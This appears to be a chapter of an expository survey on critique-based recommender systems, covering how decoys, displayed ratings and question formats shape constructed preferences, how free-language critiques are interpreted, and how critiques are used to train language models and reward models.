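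Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suggest that decoys work mainly when numbers describe every attribute, as when a toaster oven has a durability rating of 7.2. In their experiments, the decoy effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room. Rath, in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, describes a 2021 study with films that found an effect of exactly zero, though he suspects such failures occur because the decoy isn't truly worse than the target. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote the psychologists who discovered the effect as saying that clear preferences will mute it.

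Personalization can reverse the decoy effect. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* reports a laboratory experiment in which a decoy increased demand for the target when everyone saw the same recommendations, but reduced it when the recommendations were personalized. The researchers suggest that a poor option among personalized recommendations makes people doubt the system.

The evidence on order is also mixed. Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues (2007), in *Persuasive Recommendation*, studied whether people favor information at the beginning and end of a list. *The Immunity of Users’ Item Selection from Serial Position Effects* (2021) reports that changing the order of an item's attributes did not affect which item people selected. *The Impact of Position and Contrast Effects in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a field experiment in which relevant items got more clicks in second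 or third place than in first, and more clicks when the items around them were irrelevant. But clicks measure attention as well as preference, since someone may click on an item only because it stands out.

Decoys and list order therefore seem to influence people mainly when they don't know or care much about the options. That supports a limited version of the constructive view, but it should worry researchers who study critiquing, because many of their participants are students making imaginary purchases from tables of numbers. A program that shows several items also creates a new set of comparisons in every cycle.

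### Displayed ratings and chosen attributes

A recommender can also influence people by showing them predictions of what they will like. Gediminas Adomavicius and his colleagues showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom and asked them to rate it from one to five stars. Most participants also saw the system's supposed prediction of their rating, which the researchers had fixed at either 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

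| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The prediction acted as an anchor, a number that pulls people's own estimates toward it. The effect was about as strong when people saw the prediction after the episode as when they saw it before, so it can't have come only from a change in how they watched. The prediction probably influenced them while they were deciding on an answer. When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the effect was much weaker and no longer statistically significant.

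In a second study, 197 people watched shows a real algorithm had selected for them, and some saw its prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. Those who saw the raised prediction gave ratings about half a star higher, relative to the algorithm's true prediction, than those who saw the lowered one. In a third study, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star the researchers added to or subtracted from a prediction.

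*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), the journal article on these studies, concludes that displayed ratings anchor a "constructed preference". The displayed ratings certainly anchored the ratings people reported, but they may not have changed how much people liked the show. Someone who enjoyed an episode may be unsure whether that means three stars or three and a half, and may use the displayed rating to decide. The researchers could have tested whether liking changed by checking whether people who saw the high prediction were also more likely to watch a second episode.

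The anchors were also far from all-powerful. If ratings move by 0.35 stars for each star of distortion, most of the rating still comes from somewhere else. The researchers ask how far people would drift if a system kept showing biased predictions. Suppose that a person would give a joke three stars without any hint, and that the system always shows her last rating plus one star. Her first biased rating would be 3.35, and the drift *d* would then grow until

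d = 0.35 × (d + 1), so d ≈ 0.54

She would settle at about 3.5 stars. If the system instead showed her last rating unchanged, the drift would shrink toward zero. This assumes the pull stays the same when people rate the joke again, which the experiments did not test.

A designer also influences users by choosing which attributes a program asks about. Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray (2003) tested this in a controlled shopping experiment. All else being equal, including an attribute in the recommendation tool made that attribute more prominent in people's purchase decisions. The effect could last into later choices made without the tool.

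People may have taken the attribute's inclusion as a hint that experts consider it important, which would be a sensible reason to pay attention to it. But the result makes it harder to tell where a preference came from. Asking people again a week later helps separate a lasting revision from noise, but if a tool can create lasting preferences, a person who gives the same answer a week later may be expressing a preference the tool created. Anthony Jameson's 2011 lecture slides suggest one way this could happen. People tend to remember their evaluations, and remembered evaluations are less affected by context than new ones, so a newly constructed preference could become stable within days.

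To tell whether critiquing uncovers preferences or constructs them, researchers would have to randomly assign people to tools that ask about different attributes, then have everyone rank the same full list some time later. If the groups still ranked the list differently, the tools would have shaped their preferences or their beliefs about the products. Giving the groups the same information about every attribute would help rule out differences in beliefs.

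### Putting reasons into words

Critiquing also requires a person to say what is wrong, and finding a reason can change what she thinks. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the students who didn't give reasons.

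Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons for liking something settle on those that are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to match. It is easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to describe its taste. If the same happens in a critiquing session, users will give more weight to an apartment's price and size and less to qualities such as how pleasant it feels.

Their experiment doesn't prove that the students who gave reasons chose worse for themselves, because a student may reasonably disagree with an expert about jam. But in a follow-up with posters, Wilson and other colleagues found that people who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied a few weeks later with the poster they took home. Whether giving reasons does harm also seems to depend on the task. In experiments by John McMackin and Slovic in 2000, it made people worse at judging advertisements but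 better at estimating facts such as the length of a river. Comparing rents and commuting times is probably closer to estimating facts, and deciding whether a flat feels like home is closer to judging advertisements.

Asking for faults might also bring out different reasons than asking for strengths. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes an imaginary custody case with one average parent and one who has both great strengths and serious drawbacks. The second parent was chosen by 64% when the question was who should get custody, and by 55% when it was who should be denied it. Such an effect would be a serious problem for critiquing, which depends on people saying what to reject. However, when Many Labs 2, a large international project, repeated the experiment with more than 7,000 people in 2018, the result went slightly in the opposite direction.

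A person's explanation of a choice may also have little to do with why she made it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed no more than 26% of these swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness, and later found it among supermarket shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

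Such explanations can also change people's preferences. In a 2014 study by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. A recommender that records the wrong item as one the user liked, and then asks her what she liked about it, might have a similar effect.

These experiments involve quick choices with nothing at stake, often between options that people like about equally. A renter would probably notice if she were given the wrong apartment. Choice blindness is therefore weak evidence that people lack preferences about things that matter to them, but better evidence that a fluent explanation of a choice can be unreliable. A program can usually rely more on the fact that a user rejected an apartment than on the reason she gives.

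### Predicting a choice or helping someone make one

How much this matters depends on what the program is for. In *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, Carenini and Poole (2002) distinguish two reasons to elicit preferences. One is to predict what people will do. The other, which they call design, is to help a person build a preference model that leads to an informed decision in line with her values.

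A company that wants to predict sales should include in its market research the influences its customers will face, such as a decoy and a star rating on its website. Someone who wants to help a customer decide should try to remove those influences. The same critique can therefore be good evidence for predicting sales but poor evidence for helping the customer decide, or the reverse.

Carenini and Poole then argue against a popular shortcut. A program can question some people thoroughly, sort them into groups with similar preferences, and ask each new user only enough to find her group and adjust its model. This works well for prediction, but they think it can fail when the purpose is to help her decide:

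1. People often have no well-defined preferences about complex or unfamiliar options, so they construct them when someone asks.
2. If the questions are fewer and simpler, people construct less.
3. A person is unlikely to understand or accept advice based on preferences she hasn't constructed.
4. The shortcut may therefore produce advice that she rejects, even if its model of her is accurate.

The first premise has good support, at least for unfamiliar choices, and the second is plausible but has less direct evidence. Chen and Pu's improved suggestions didn't measurably change decision accuracy, which is mild evidence against the idea that shortcuts do harm. But accuracy doesn't measure whether people understood why a product suited them.

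The third premise is the weakest. People often accept recommendations without much thought, as many of the music chatbot's users probably did. The greater danger may be that users accept advice they would have questioned if they had first formed their own view. Carenini and Poole's conclusion would then need changing, but they would still be right that the user has lost a chance to think.

Their conclusion also raises the question of what makes a model of someone's preferences accurate if she hasn't formed them yet. Carenini and Poole answer that the model could be accurate by matching the one that thorough elicitation would have produced. This assumes that thorough elicitation would lead her to one particular result, which the experiments on question formats give some reason to doubt.

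One could test the argument by giving two groups the same recommendation, one after a thorough interview and the other after a few questions. If Carenini and Poole are right, the second group should find the recommendation harder to explain and be more likely to reject it. As remedies, Carenini and Poole suggest that a program could keep the questions that contribute most to forming a preference, though nobody yet knew how to measure that, or explain its advice in enough detail to make the user think.

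They raise a related problem for programs that learn from behavior, such as Shearin and Lieberman's rental agent. Suppose the student rejects every apartment above 500 francs. If she is weighing all the attributes, price must matter enormously to her. If she is using elimination by aspects to save effort, her rejections show only that she looked at price first and had a cutoff. The program has to work out which strategy she is using before it can interpret her critiques.

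Critiquing starts with the available options, so it also conflicts with the value-focused thinking that Keeney recommends and that Carenini and Poole endorse. Someone who gets an unexpected job offer will usually compare it with her current job. Keeney would have her first decide what she wants from a job and then look for jobs that provide it, so that the options at hand don't limit what she considers important. But FlatFinder's users stated more preferences when they saw well-chosen examples, so people who are asked for their goals without examples may leave some out. A program could get some of both benefits by asking for goals first and then showing examples to find out what the person forgot.

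### A building code for preferences

If people construct preferences, some constructions may be sounder than others. Payne and his co-authors therefore propose a "building code" that lists common faults in how people form preferences and suggests how to avoid them. The idea builds on *Valuing Environmental Resources*, in which Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted surveys about the environment to help people work out their values instead of expecting them to have a price ready.

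One common fault is avoiding trade-offs. A remedy is swing weights, which make people consider how much each attribute varies. In the student's catalogue, rents run from 400 to 800 francs and distances from two to 32 minutes. The interviewer asks her to imagine a place that rents for 800 francs and is 32 minutes away, and to say whether she would rather reduce the rent to 400 francs or the distance to two minutes. Suppose she picks the rent and says the shorter distance would be worth half as much. Thirty minutes are then worth 200 francs to her, or about seven francs a minute.

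The interviewer can then tell her that her answers imply she would pay only about 47 francs more to live seven minutes closer. If that sounds wrong to her, she can change her answer. The code is meant to produce preferences that are based on reason and reflection, come from a transparent process, and have been given thought in proportion to the importance of the question.

The obvious objection is that the interviewer will build her own values into the result. The code partly answers this because it doesn't set what a minute should be worth, and it lets the student see and correct the result. Slovic endorses a similar standard for decision analysis generally, where "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome".

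But the choice of process can favor an outcome. In the highway safety problem, most people chose to save more lives, yet when they had to balance lives against dollars explicitly, almost all favored the cheaper program. An interviewer who makes people spell out trade-offs will tend to get the second answer. She can argue that this answer is more considered, but someone who thinks putting a price on lives is a mistake will say the method determined the answer.

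Some people also reject certain trade-offs on principle. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* describes Robin Gregory's work on distinguishing trade-offs that are merely difficult, where a decision aid may help, from those that are taboo, where the interviewer must respect a refusal. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that neutral questions and answers are a poor fit for some environmental values, especially ethical ones, and examines stories and other indirect methods as alternatives. Stories influence people too, so switching to them does not remove the method's influence on the answers.

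The jam experiment suggests that, even in ordinary choices, looking for reasons may make people neglect what they can't easily describe. If so, a procedure based on reasons won't always improve their preferences. An interviewer could guard against this by asking for an overall impression first, then going through the attributes, and discussing any disagreement between the two.

Slovic describes a similar problem that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about medicine. Doctors who explain the options and leave the decision to the patient may believe they are respecting a preference the patient already has. If their explanation helps form that preference, they have more influence than they think. MacLean wants doctors to consciously accept this influence and use it without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules for this.

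Researchers can at least check how much an interviewer influences people's conclusions. Two interviewers who follow the same code could each question a random half of a group. If the two halves reach systematically different conclusions, the code allows interviewers to impose their own values. If the conclusions agree, that source of influence is small, although the code itself could still be pushing everyone in the same direction. To detect that, researchers would have to compare the code with another they considered equally sound.

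The building code doesn't dictate answers, but it can still be accused of imposing values, because it favors people who are willing to compare everything with everything else. The imposition is mild for someone choosing a flat, who has to trade rent against distance anyway. It is more serious for someone who refuses to trade a particular thing for anything else. A program should let her decline such a question and record that she declined, because assigning a very large weight instead would record a trade-off she refused to make.

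## What changes when critiques are written in free language

A button limits what a user can say, but it also makes her meaning clear. When the student presses "cheaper", she can only mean that she wants a lower rent. In dynamic critiquing, the program can also satisfy any compound critique it offers her, because it builds these critiques from the items that remain. Programs that let users set their own requirements already lacked this guarantee, and many people in the Toronto restaurant study reached a dead end as a result.

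Free language removes the other two guarantees as well. A user who types "It doesn't look good for a date" about a restaurant hasn't named an attribute or a direction, and the catalogue may have no field for what she means. But she can object to things the designer never thought to list.

### From a complaint to another restaurant

To act on her complaint, a program has to do four things:

1. work out which attributes she is talking about, such as noise, lighting or the distance between tables
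2. infer what she would like instead, perhaps somewhere "more romantic"
3. decide how far this preference reaches: tonight's dinner, every date, or every restaurant she ever asks about
4. find a restaurant that is more romantic than the one on display and still meets her other wishes

Bursztyn, Healey and colleagues (2021), in *It doesn't look good for a date*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to turn critiques into preferences. They gave it ten examples, such as "Too expensive" followed by "I prefer a more affordable place". Then they added a new critique and the words "I prefer", and let the model finish the sentence. They judged the result accurate for 298 of 340 critiques (88%). One failure was "Jalapeños are my limit", which GPT-3 turned into a preference for food without jalapeños. The speaker could presumably eat jalapeños but nothing hotter.

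The researchers then used the rewritten preferences to search positive customer reviews of 15 restaurants for the sentence closest in meaning. A human judge found that the top sentence suited the user 57% of the time with the rewritten preferences, compared with 26% with the original critiques. Critiques make poor search terms because they mention what the user wants to avoid. For example, a search for "I don't really like seafood" returned a sentence from a reviewer who had enjoyed the scallops.

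Rewriting can also add things the user never said. GPT-3 turned the seafood complaint into "I prefer beef or chicken", and the paper presents this as a success, but the speaker might be a vegetarian. The people who made the critiques did not check the results, so the test could not catch this kind of mistake.

The test also left out the reference item, which is the restaurant the user was looking at. Most of the critiques came from a collection of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "I'm not a big meat eater". The program could find a romantic restaurant but could not check whether it was more romantic than the previous one.

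Bursztyn and colleagues left for future work the question of how broadly a critique applies, which matters a great deal for a program that remembers its users. If the program stores "prefers romantic restaurants" after a user plans a date, it may suggest a romantic restaurant for lunch with her boss, but if it stores nothing, she will have to explain her preference again before the next date.

Newer systems do keep such a record. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi et al., 2026) describes one that Meta built for a social media feed. Users can type or say what they want more or less of, and the system keeps a written profile of their likes and dislikes. It merges similar entries, strengthens those that recur and removes contradictory ones. A language model then scores each candidate post against the profile, and the system drops those that score too low.

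The scoring model was right on 95.8% of 1,029 examples labeled by people. The published figures imply that fewer than one in ten of those examples was a match, so a model that always answered "no match" would have been right more than 90% of the time. The model's results on matches are more informative. It found 75% of the matching posts, and 76% of the posts it called matches were correct. Before Meta trained it for this task, it found 49% of the matching posts, and only 32% of the posts it called matches were correct.

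Meta chose a small model, Llama 3 8B, because the feed needs fast responses. Larger models may do better. The test also starts from a profile already written in words, so these figures would not reflect any complaint the system misinterpreted when it wrote the profile.

### Words that mean different things to different people

Even after correctly rewriting a critique, the program still has to interpret a word like "romantic". Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, call this a soft attribute. They define it as a property that is not a verifiable fact everyone can agree on, but it makes sense to say that one item has more of it than another. The predictability of a film's plot is a soft attribute, but the name of its director is not.

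They chose 60 soft attributes that people had used in conversations about films, then measured them by asking workers to compare films rather than score them. Each worker first marked which of 300 popular films they had seen. The program picked one film the worker had seen as the reference item and showed them about ten others they had also seen. For "romantic", the worker sorted these into films that were less romantic than the reference item, about as romantic, and more romantic. Almost 6,000 sorting tasks produced about 250,000 comparisons between pairs of films.

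The researchers then calculated how often people agreed about which of two films had more of an attribute, counting "about the same" as agreement with either answer. Their scores look high, but the formula as printed gives two people who flatly disagree a score of 0.5 instead of 0, because it also compares each person's answer with itself. Most pairs of films had only two raters. For two raters, a score of *a* means that they flatly disagreed about a share of 2 × (1 − *a*) of the film pairs:

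| Attribute | Agreement score | Implied share of flat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scary | 0.962 | 8% |
| Violent | 0.946 | 11% |
| Romantic | 0.885 | 23% |
| Original | 0.808 | 38% |
| Boring | 0.791 | 42% |
| Overrated | 0.766 | 47% |

Two people who answered "more" or "less" by flipping coins would disagree half the time. Learning that one user finds a film overrated therefore tells a program almost nothing about whether the next user will.

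"Violent" is a much safer word, since the sorting task shows that people mostly agree on which films are more violent. But the task doesn't show that they agree on how much violence is too much. When a viewer calls a film too violent, the program learns only that her limit is below that film, and it must then decide how much less violent the next suggestion should be. Workers put about a third of the films in the "about the same" pile, so a film that is only very slightly less violent may not satisfy her. But as Balog and colleagues point out, someone who asks for something less violent than a very violent film probably isn't asking for no violence at all.

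They also tested how well programs could rank films by an attribute, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Methods that searched film reviews for the attribute's name scored between 0.11 and 0.14. A method trained on the workers' own comparisons scored 0.49, and it came close to that with judgments from only about 20 workers per attribute. Simple word matching scored up to 0.80 on an older kind of test, which measures only whether a program can separate films users have tagged "action" from films they haven't, so researchers who relied on that test could easily have thought the problem was mostly solved.

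The trained method did worst on the words people disagree about. It gives everyone the same ranking, so when two viewers disagree about which film is more boring, it must be wrong for one of them. A better program would learn what each user means, or at least detect when it needs to ask. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), a paper on modeling soft attributes interactively, grades attributes in steps from measurable to very soft. A program could use such a grade to act at once on "less scary" but respond to "less boring" by asking what the user found boring.

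### How people say what they want

People who talk to a human recommender rarely make critiques. For *A Workflow Analysis of Context-driven Conversational Recommendation*, Lyu, Rana and colleagues (2021) recorded 12 spoken conversations in Toronto. In each, one person looked for a restaurant for a business dinner, a Valentine's date or a family brunch, and another with more experience of such occasions made suggestions. Critiques made up 3.6% of what the seekers said. Questions about a suggested restaurant were more than twice as common, at 9.5%.

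Some of these questions implied preferences. "Do they have any parking spots?" can be a request for information, but it also suggests that the person plans to drive. In the conversations that reached a second recommendation, the seekers had asked about 12 features, and the recommenders addressed six of them when explaining a later suggestion. One seeker said her question was "not a hard requirement". Another asked whether a restaurant had a patio, heard that it didn't, and then asked for one that did.

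A program that learns only from complaints will therefore miss much of what users reveal. A recommender should also count a question as evidence of a preference, but weaker evidence than a direct statement like "I want a patio". Twelve conversations are too few to estimate how much weaker it is.

Lyu and colleagues also report that optional preferences rose from 1.7% of all preferences before the first recommendation to 58.7% afterward. This fits the evidence from FlatFinder that examples bring out preferences people hadn't stated. But the researchers classified critiques and direct statements as firm requirements, and questions about a restaurant as optional preferences. Nobody can ask whether a restaurant has a patio before hearing of the restaurant, so some of the increase comes from how the researchers defined optional preferences.

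Subjective preferences seem to be harder to put into words than factual ones. *Narrative Recommendations based on Natural Language Preference Elicitation for a Virtual Assistant* (Martina, Musto and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 103 people described their taste in films to a chatbot. The researchers told one group to mention only facts, such as actors and directors. The other group could also mention subjective qualities, such as an amazing soundtrack. Only 23% of the preferences that the chatbot recognized were subjective. If that figure covers both groups, it understates how often people mention subjective qualities when they are free to, because half of them were told to mention only facts. But in earlier trials, people had felt uncomfortable when they could mention only subjective qualities.

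The first recommendation satisfied 88% of the people who could mention both subjective and factual preferences, compared with 78% of those who could mention only facts. The researchers conclude that subjective preferences lead to better recommendations when people manage to express them. That is plausible, but with about 50 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The trial also compared people who were allowed to use subjective words with people who weren't, so it doesn't show that those who actually used them got better recommendations.

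Many users can't answer factual questions. A salesperson might ask how thick a bicycle's tires should be, when all the customer knows is that she wants to ride to work. *Soliciting User Preferences in Conversational Recommender Systems via Usage-related Questions* (Kostric, Balog and Radlinski, 2021) proposes asking about the intended use instead. The paper's program finds these uses by searching product reviews for sentences that describe a feature and contain "for" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", such as "The fat tires are perfect for conquering tough terrain". A language model then turns the sentence into a question: "Would you like a bike that is great for conquering tough terrain?"

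The researchers collected 1,115 review sentences about 12 kinds of product, from tents to espresso machines. Workers wrote questions for 838 of them and marked the other 277 as unusable. The researchers trained the model on 80% of this data and tested it on the rest. The largest version was 88% accurate at telling usable sentences from unusable ones. Some of its questions were useless, including "Do you need a grill that is good for grilling certain things?" Others asked about three uses at once, so a "yes" would not show which one the customer had in mind.

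Kostric and colleagues did not test whether the answers lead to better recommendations, but there is good reason to think they could. A customer who has to name a tire width may guess, just as the student might when a form asks for a type of housing. If she says what the bicycle is for instead, she can leave the choice of features to a program that may have better information about bicycles. Similarly, someone who says a restaurant "doesn't look good for a date" is vague about attributes because she is thinking about her evening, and she leaves the program to work out which attributes would suit it.

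### Recommenders people can talk to

Whether users prefer words or menus depends on what the menus offer. In *Mixed-Modality Interaction in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Ma, Kleemann and Ziegler (2021) showed 54 people videos and screenshots of a bicycle shop's chatbot. Participants rated free text 3.6 out of 5 for enjoyment and gave 4.3 to menus attached to the recommended bicycle, which let the customer change one of its features directly. They also expected these menus to support their search better, but rated the two about the same for precision.

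The participants' comments explain some of this. Those who liked the menus said the options saved time and gave them ideas. Some worried that the chatbot would misunderstand free text. Those who preferred free text said it felt more like talking to a person, and that menus might not include what they wanted to say. But the participants only watched someone else use the chatbot, and this was in 2021, when chatbots misunderstood people more often.

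In a more recent trial, people used the system themselves. For *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) added a text box to a film recommender. They had language models write sample requests and judge how well various films fit them, then used 220,000 of these judgments to train a faster model to predict the fit. When someone types a request, the recommender combines the predicted fit with its usual score, based on the person's past ratings. It can handle requests that no menu would include, such as films with bad weather, or films with the "vibe" of *Her* that aren't about AI.

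Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, spent eight minutes with this version and eight minutes with one that had only filters for genre and decade. They rated both on a seven-point scale:

| | Text box and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Control over recommendations | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
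| Effort | 3.6 | 3.4 |

All of these differences except the one in effort are statistically significant. People had already seen 5% of the films recommended with the text box, compared with 15% without it. The share of films they marked as interesting hardly differed (16% with the text box and 14% without).

In this trial, free language beat two coarse filters, which are a much weaker baseline than the menus in the bicycle shop. The participants were film enthusiasts who rated their satisfaction without watching the films. They found it far easier to say what they wanted, but liked the resulting recommendations only somewhat more. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that free language helps people express what they want than that it leads them to better choices.

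One participant wrote a detailed request in the text box, then decided to be vague on purpose because "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". A program built on the assumption that users are as informative as possible would wrongly infer that she didn't care about genre because she hadn't mentioned it. Asking her to be more specific would spoil the surprise.

The recommender also has to decide what "funny but not mean" looks like in a film, and all of its training judgments came from language models. This probably does little harm for a word like "scary", on which people largely agree, but for "boring" the recommender will apply the language models' standard unless the user explains her own.

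Meta tested its system on a much larger scale, in a months-long trial with adults in the United States and Canada. Here the language model wrote the critiques, reading each post and offering a few specific reasons for wanting less of it next to fixed options such as "spam". Users picked the generated reasons 76% of the time. Adding the new options did not improve the feed on its own, but when the system also acted on the answers, people dismissed 1.7% fewer posts and disliked 2.7% fewer.

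For this trial, Meta counted only feedback through these buttons, not typed or spoken requests. The results therefore apply to better-worded critiques suggested by the system, not to free language. The buttons may still be more practical for a feed, since Xu and colleagues say few users volunteer feedback of any kind. But as with other suggested critiques, if the language model misjudges why a post annoys someone, she may pick the nearest reason offered, and the system will store that reason in her profile as her own.

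### Simulated critics

Trials with people are slow, so developers increasingly use language models to simulate users. Before their human study, Carroll and colleagues gave a language model a target list of films and up to three attempts to steer the recommender toward it. Typed requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the distance that remained after using the best filters, depending on how far away the target was. Like the simulated shoppers in the first tests of dynamic critiquing, this simulated user had a fixed target from the start. The experiment shows how far typed requests can move the recommender, but it didn't test whether people can come up with effective requests.

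Simulated critiques are also used to train recommenders. *SimRec* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from simulated conversations, in which a simulated user gives feedback when a recommendation doesn't match its needs. If simulated users' critiques differ from people's in content or wording, the recommender will learn to serve simulated users instead of people.

Simulated users word their messages differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with people in conversations with a customer service program. Among the people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also gave more specific details and made fewer accusations. A recommender trained on them will get many examples of full, polite explanations and few of short, blunt critiques such as "nah,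 too pricey".

Simulated users may also be too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in a widely used test of customer service programs, the simulated user can't abandon its goal. Real users can leave without finding anything they want, as some of Entree's visitors may have done.

A good simulated user should become more critical when the recommendations get worse. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this by having people shop for clothes with either a good recommender or a deliberately bad one and say how satisfied or frustrated they were. They collected more than 4,000 conversations, then compared several simulated users with the real ones. All the simulated users were noticeably unrealistic, but those built from data on real conversations adapted better to an unfamiliar kind of recommender than one given only written instructions.

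Simulated users can also complain about as often as people do but for different reasons. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares what people wrote at a given point in real chatbot conversations with what simulated users write at the same point. When the chatbot disagreed, the amount of pushback changed far less for the main simulator, a GPT model, than for real users. The simulator tended to repeat its request instead. Its objections depended much more on whether the chatbot had made a factual error, and it sometimes corrected the position it was supposed to be defending. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users.

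Such a simulator would be particularly bad at standing in for the woman with the date. She objects to the restaurant because she has pictured her evening there and doesn't like it, even though the program may have described the address, price and menu correctly. A developer can instruct a simulated user to want somewhere romantic, but then the developer has already decided what the complaint means, which the recommender needs to learn from her.

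## Critiques as training data for language models

Developers who train a language model on critiques of its answers need to separate critiques of correctness from critiques of preference. Someone else can check a critique of correctness, such as "This step is wrong", by redoing the calculation, running the code or looking up the fact, and if the critique is right, it holds for every user. With a critique of preference, such as "Too blunt", only the person who made it can say whether a new answer fixes the problem, and another reader may have found the original too soft.

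Critiques of correctness can make a model much more useful, but they reveal little about what people value. For example, a critique that corrects 17 × 6 from 112 to 102 teaches a model some arithmetic. Value learning depends on critiques of preference, which are harder to interpret and test. Most of the reported gains from training on critiques involve correctness alone or a mixture of correctness and preference.

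The wording of a critique doesn't always show whether it is about correctness or preference. "Too long" is about correctness if the user asked for 100 words and got 300, but about preference if she set no limit. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for such cases. A comment is a "Fix" if every answer that fully satisfies the original request would have the property the user is asking for. It is a "Spec", an optional refinement, if only some of those answers would have it. It is "Null" if it gives the model nothing to aim for, as when the user changes the subject. In the paper's example, a factual correction and a length limit are Fixes, a wish for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null.

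The researchers had a language model split users' follow-up messages into separate points and sort them by this rule. In a collection of real conversations, about 19% of the points were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. By this count, users ask for optional changes about twice as often as they point out something the answer had to get right. However, these categories don't exactly match whether an answer is correct. If a user asks for gentle comments and gets harsh ones, her complaint is a Fix, but she is the only judge of what is gentle.

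### What a model keeps of a critique

Suppose a job applicant asks a chatbot what is wrong with her cover letter. It replies that the opening is dull and the second paragraph is padding, and she says the reply is too blunt. A developer can turn this exchange into training data in several ways.

In an early method, used by Jérémy Scheurer and his colleagues in 2022 and 2023, the developer has the model revise its reply in response to a critique, then trains it to give the revised reply from the start. As Tayal, Sharma and colleagues note in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critique is then left out of the training data. The revised reply may be gentler, but it may also be longer or omit the point about padding, and the model will learn those changes too. The data also doesn't show that the gentler tone was one applicant's preference.

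Later methods keep the critique. Tayal and colleagues describe two, ALT from 2024 and a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues. Both show the model the feedback during training, so that it learns how answers should change in response. Such a model could serve both an applicant who wants gentle comments and one who wants blunt ones, as long as each says so. It may also learn to follow mistaken critiques.

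Language models can be trained specifically to use critiques. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), a "student" model works on a mathematics problem over several turns while a "teacher" model that has the answer comments on its attempts. The student earns a reward only if it reaches a correct solution. Training on mathematics also made the student better at using feedback on code, and vice versa. All of these critiques were about correctness. Cook and colleagues leave cases where the goal changes during the conversation, such as interactive recommendation, for later work.

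Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, instead train a model to write the critique. They let a model attempt customer service and online shopping tasks, then have an expert model review each step. Where the expert finds a mistake, it explains the problem and gives a corrected action. The researchers leave the mistake in the record, add a message saying that the step was wrong, and train the model to produce the expert's explanation and correction. They compared this with several alternatives, using four models on two sets of tasks:

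| What the model learned to produce after a mistake | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 43% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake removed from the record | 51% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake left in | 52% |
| The critique alone | 57% |
| The critique and the corrected action | 60% |

Training on the critique alone did better than training on the correction alone in all eight combinations of model and task. This is strong evidence that an explanation can teach a model something that a corrected action doesn't. Compared with training on corrected actions with the mistakes removed, the full method gained 27 points for one small model on the shopping tasks, which raises the average, and between 1 and 11 points elsewhere.

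These critiques were about correctness too, even in the shopping tasks. A purchase counted as a success if it met every constraint in the shopper's request, and the request never changed. The expert could also see the reference actions and the scoring criteria, which a critic of preferences wouldn't have. Without that information, success on the customer service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller models. The applicant has no such reference to give a critic, so the critic would have to ask her what she would consider gentle enough.

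### Teaching a reward model to give reasons

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before they pick the better one. Developers usually reward them only for picking correctly, and with two options, a model will often do so for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such critiques with ones written by people. The critiques didn't match the human ones well enough in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

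Their remedy is to pay the reward model a bonus for giving the same reasons as the human annotator:

- wrong pick: 0
- right pick: 1
- right pick and a matching critique: 1 + λ, where λ is the size of the bonus

To decide whether two critiques match, another language model extracts the main points of each. The score is twice the number of shared points divided by the total number of points in both critiques, and the critiques match if it exceeds 0.5. If the annotator makes two points and the reward model makes three, one shared point gives a score of 2/5, or 0.4, which is too low to earn the bonus, while two shared points give 0.8, which is enough.

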